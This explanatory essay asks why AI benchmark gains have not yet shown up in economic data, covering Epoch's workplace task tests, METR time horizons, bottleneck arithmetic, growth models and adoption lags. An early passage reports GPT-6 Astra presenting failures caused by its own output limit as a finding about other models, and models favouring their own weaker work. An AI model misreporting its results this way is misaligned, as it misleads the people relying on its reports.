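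Epoch's staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that required judgment. In one example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from but still made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

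The next round, published on November 17, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in systems that are supposed to check their own work.

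The 17-point gap between the two leaders matters to the essay's argument because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Someone comparing them on the index would have had no reason to expect such a difference at work. But with so few tasks, one or two very good or bad results can noticeably move an average, and a small research institute isn't a typical employer.

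Epoch's choice of tasks also makes AI look somewhat less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the score no longer measures performance on the whole job.

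Hong and colleagues suggest that this standard helps explain the missing economic impact, since a manager would still send back work that meets 65% of the requirements. The value of such a draft depends on how long it takes to check and fix. Suppose a report takes an employee 10 hours to write. If checking an AI draft takes 2 hours and fixing it takes 5, the employer saves 3 hours. If the errors are scattered through the text and fixing them takes 9 hours, checking and fixing take 11 hours in total, and the employee would do better to start from scratch, as Ho did with his article. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as AI reaches the full standard on more tasks, because people can then hand those tasks over completely. Smaller savings can come earlier wherever mistakes are easy to find and fix.

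## What the gap implies for the speed of economic change

The 2025 essay explains why benchmark scores had risen without much economic change, but not when larger effects will come. Its argument is consistent with both fast and slow economic change. If the tests merely overstated what AI could do, the effects may be late but could still arrive as quickly as the scores rose. The gap between scores and effects will widen, however, if AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests. Other writers have tried to work out which is more likely, and their inferences go well beyond the essay.

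### A fixed delay or a slower trend

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (November 2025), computer scientist Boaz Barak approaches the question through METR's time horizons. METR plots each leading model's horizon at a 50% success rate against the model's release date. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points fall close to a straight line. Barak distinguishes what lowers the whole line (its intercept) from what makes it less steep (its slope).

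If the "messiness tax" on real work is constant, as Barak suspects, it only lowers the line, and the result is a fixed delay. Suppose horizons on real work are always a fraction *c* of those on benchmarks, and both double every *d* months. Real work then needs log₂(1/*c*) doublings to reach the level that benchmarks show today:

delay = *d* × log₂(1/*c*)

With made-up values of *c* = 1/8 and *d* = 6, the delay is three doublings, or 18 months, whether a task takes an hour or a month.

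If horizons on real work also double more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Suppose the benchmark horizon is eight hours and doubles every six months, while the horizon on real work is one hour and doubles every nine. AI then needs 27 months to handle eight-hour tasks at work. It reaches 64-hour tasks on benchmarks after 18 months and at work after 54, a lag of 36 months. Each further doubling of task length adds three months to the lag.

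In November 2025, Barak reported that METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, or as little as three months counting only models released after 2024. If *c* is still 1/8, the delay is 21 months with the longer doubling time and nine months with the shorter one.

The value of *c* is harder to pin down and probably differs between kinds of work, but METR's data give a rough range. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 26 minutes at 80%, about a fifth as long. With a seven-month doubling time, an employer who needs the higher success rate waits about 17 months longer. METR found similar doubling times at both success rates, so this part of the gap looks like a fixed delay. Horizons for clicking tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter, which gives a delay of three to four years by the same formula.

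METR's results from other fields are sparse, but they also broadly fit a straight line, some with a steeper slope. These results come from tests too, so they can't show what happens inside a firm. Progress could slow if developers can't keep increasing computing power exponentially, or in fields where AI has to learn from physical experiments. It could speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI.

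If the gap is a fixed delay, economic change could be very fast once it started. Barak roughly assumes that the share of tasks longer than a given length is inversely proportional to that length, so each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the share of tasks it can't yet do. With a six-month doubling time, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to 97% in two years. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores the time firms take to adopt what is already possible. Over the past 80 years, automation has spread steadily, by only a single-digit percentage a year.

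### Why bottlenecks limit the gain

The limited gain for a team that spends a fifth of its hours on writing is one case of a general rule, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, output per hour rises by this factor:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does 60% of the work (*s* = 0.6) ten times faster (*k* = 10), output rises about 2.2-fold. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 40% would limit the gain to 2.5-fold.

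| Share of the job AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

Once AI does its share of a job ten times as fast, further speed adds little to output. If AI speeds up 60% of the work, going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises output by about 13%. Keeping the speed at 10 times but extending AI's help to 90% of the work more than doubles output. Barak cites a model by the economist Benjamin Jones in which large productivity gains in research likewise require AI to be much faster than people and to handle all but a few tasks.

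Higher scores on coding tests may add little to the economy if AI has improved only at the part of a programmer's job it already speeds up.

The same limit applies to whole industries. Barak estimates that software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by only about 2%, unless cheaper software also made other industries more productive. He puts mental work at 30% of the economy or more. Automating 30% of the economy would raise GDP by about 43%, or 3.6% a year if it took a decade.

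Cheaper production also shifts spending toward whatever remains hard to automate, which economists call the Baumol effect. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of farming, which fell from 90% of the economy to 0.8% after machines took over most of the work. Further gains in farming now hardly affect the size of the economy. If AI makes legal research and programming very cheap, they too may shrink as a share of the economy, while health care and housing hold back growth.

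### Two estimates of future growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to have a small effect on economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts his estimate at less than 2% of extra US GDP over ten years. Barak puts it at about 0.1% a year, compared with the bank Goldman Sachs's estimate of about 1.5% a year. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over within the decade by the average cost saving on those tasks. In round numbers, if AI took over 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 15%, the gain would be 0.75%. His estimate will be too low if AI can profitably do many more tasks by then than he assumes.

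Epoch AI's own model, described in its technical paper *GATE* (2025), produces much faster growth. It combines models of how computing power improves AI, which tasks AI can then automate, and how the economy grows. Investment pays for computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks. That raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Growth can be very fast because a company can add AI workers as quickly as it can obtain chips, whereas a human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate.

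With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of them.

These figures can be consistent with the bottleneck formula, because the formula limits the size of the gain but not how quickly it arrives. It limits the gain from speeding up 30% of the work to 1.43-fold, but an economy that grew that much in two years would be growing by about 20% a year. GATE's bottlenecks are also somewhat weaker, because firms in the model can partly replace one kind of task with another. With the default setting, if one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 6% more of it relative to the other. The formula for a single job assumes no such substitution.

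Acemoglu and GATE therefore differ more about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon, than about whether bottlenecks exist. Benchmarks could in principle help answer those questions, so it matters a lot whether they overstate AI's abilities.

Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default settings "far too aggressive to be plausible", consider the resulting growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, and don't treat the model's numbers as forecasts. Ho's later forecasts for his own job at Epoch AI were far more cautious.

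They also added three assumptions to the model to slow growth. AI developers earn only part of the benefit they create and so invest less, investors don't know how much automation is possible, and workers can't move from automated tasks to other ones. With all three, the simulated economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

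GATE also leaves out some obstacles altogether, including the time new technology takes to spread, the robots that manual work would require, and companies with enough market power to hold back supply. It counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if no firm uses AI for it yet. But it also leaves out general productivity growth and the possibility that AI improves itself very quickly without more computing power, either of which would speed up growth.

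The GATE model put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. That is about sixty times the actual investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts at a little over $400 billion in *Financing the AI Buildout*. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. They think the world may be investing too little, but acknowledge that investors may see something important that the model lacks. The fast growth the model predicts depends partly on this investment, so the mismatch is a good reason to doubt its timing. It is weaker evidence against the basic mechanism, and Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is a mistake to be highly confident either for or against explosive growth.

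Inference Magazine's estimate falls between the two. Its growth model implies that AI would add 3% to 9% a year in the near future, probably toward the lower end because of bottlenecks. Even 3% would be far more than Acemoglu expects.

### The effect of building data centers

The 2026 economic data combine two largely unrelated effects of AI. Spending on data center construction and equipment raises GDP even if the data centers turn out to be of little use, while using AI raises GDP only if people produce more with it.

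Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the US railroad or electrification booms took.

The effect on GDP has been much smaller than the spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the buildout. In the model, the buildout alone raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because companies import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to US GDP. The buildout and the accompanying stock market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model. The effect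 would roughly reverse if the boom ended.

A year earlier, in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure from Furman, who calculated that investment in computer equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of that year. That figure covers all such investment, not just AI, and includes imported equipment. It also doesn't show how the economy would have performed without the boom. Furman pointed out at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without it, which would have helped other industries grow.

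### The effect of using AI

Furman sees a small productivity gain from the use of AI but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large" and leaves it out of the estimates above. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on employment. They did most of their analysis by June 2026.

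US productivity has been growing faster. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. If AI had caused the whole increase of 1.1 percentage points, its effect would already be about ten times the annual gain Acemoglu expects. But CSIS considers the data too limited to settle the matter, and Carollo and colleagues think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

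AI companies' sales were still small compared with the economy in 2026. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Software is only about 2% of the economy, so these companies' share of GDP must be small. Their costs have risen sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending reflects the demand Anthropic expects as well as the demand it already has, so it is a worse measure of AI's current value than revenue.

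Surveys show more change than the national statistics do. In August 2026, Epoch AI published a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. This is evidence that AI output is good enough to replace some human work. But a worker who hands over one short task a month counts the same as one who hands over half the job. The answers also don't show what the coworkers did with the time this freed, which determines whether total output rose.

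Widespread but light use would explain how the survey and the statistics can both be right. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. According to a November 2026 headline in Central Banking's *Weekly round-up of Economics articles*, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not the technology, set the pace, and that use is "wide but shallow". If people use AI in 5% of all working hours and it saves a fifth of the time in those hours, the total saving is 1% of working time, even though every user sees a large benefit.

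### What slow adoption explains

Flaws in test design can explain why AI is less useful at work than its scores suggest, but not why firms make little use of AI for tasks it already does well. The history of earlier technologies is more helpful for explaining that. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920, as Inference Magazine recounts. Its largest effects on productivity took 40 years to appear. Electric motors worked, but factories needed time to replace their equipment and reorganize production around them.

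AI could spread faster, since most office workers already have the computers and internet connections they need. Its price is also unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But that decline doesn't make it cheaper to have an employee check the result, or to change who approves a contract or who is responsible for a mistake. A newsletter essay in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argues that most of AI's value will come from automating tasks across the whole economy rather than from speeding up research. Epoch's summary adds that this could happen gradually over years or even decades, as organizations adopt AI one by one.

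The time firms take to adopt AI adds to any lag between its benchmark results and its ability at work. If AI needs 18 months to do at work what it does on a benchmark, and firms then need three years to reorganize around it, the economic effect comes four and a half years after the benchmark result. Better tests could reveal the lag in ability, but firms would still need the same time to reorganize.

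Comparing firms that use the same models could help show which explanation matters more. If the tests mainly overstate AI's abilities, even firms that have reorganized around AI should gain little. If slow adoption is the main cause, those firms should already be well ahead of their competitors, but there are too few of them to move the national average much.
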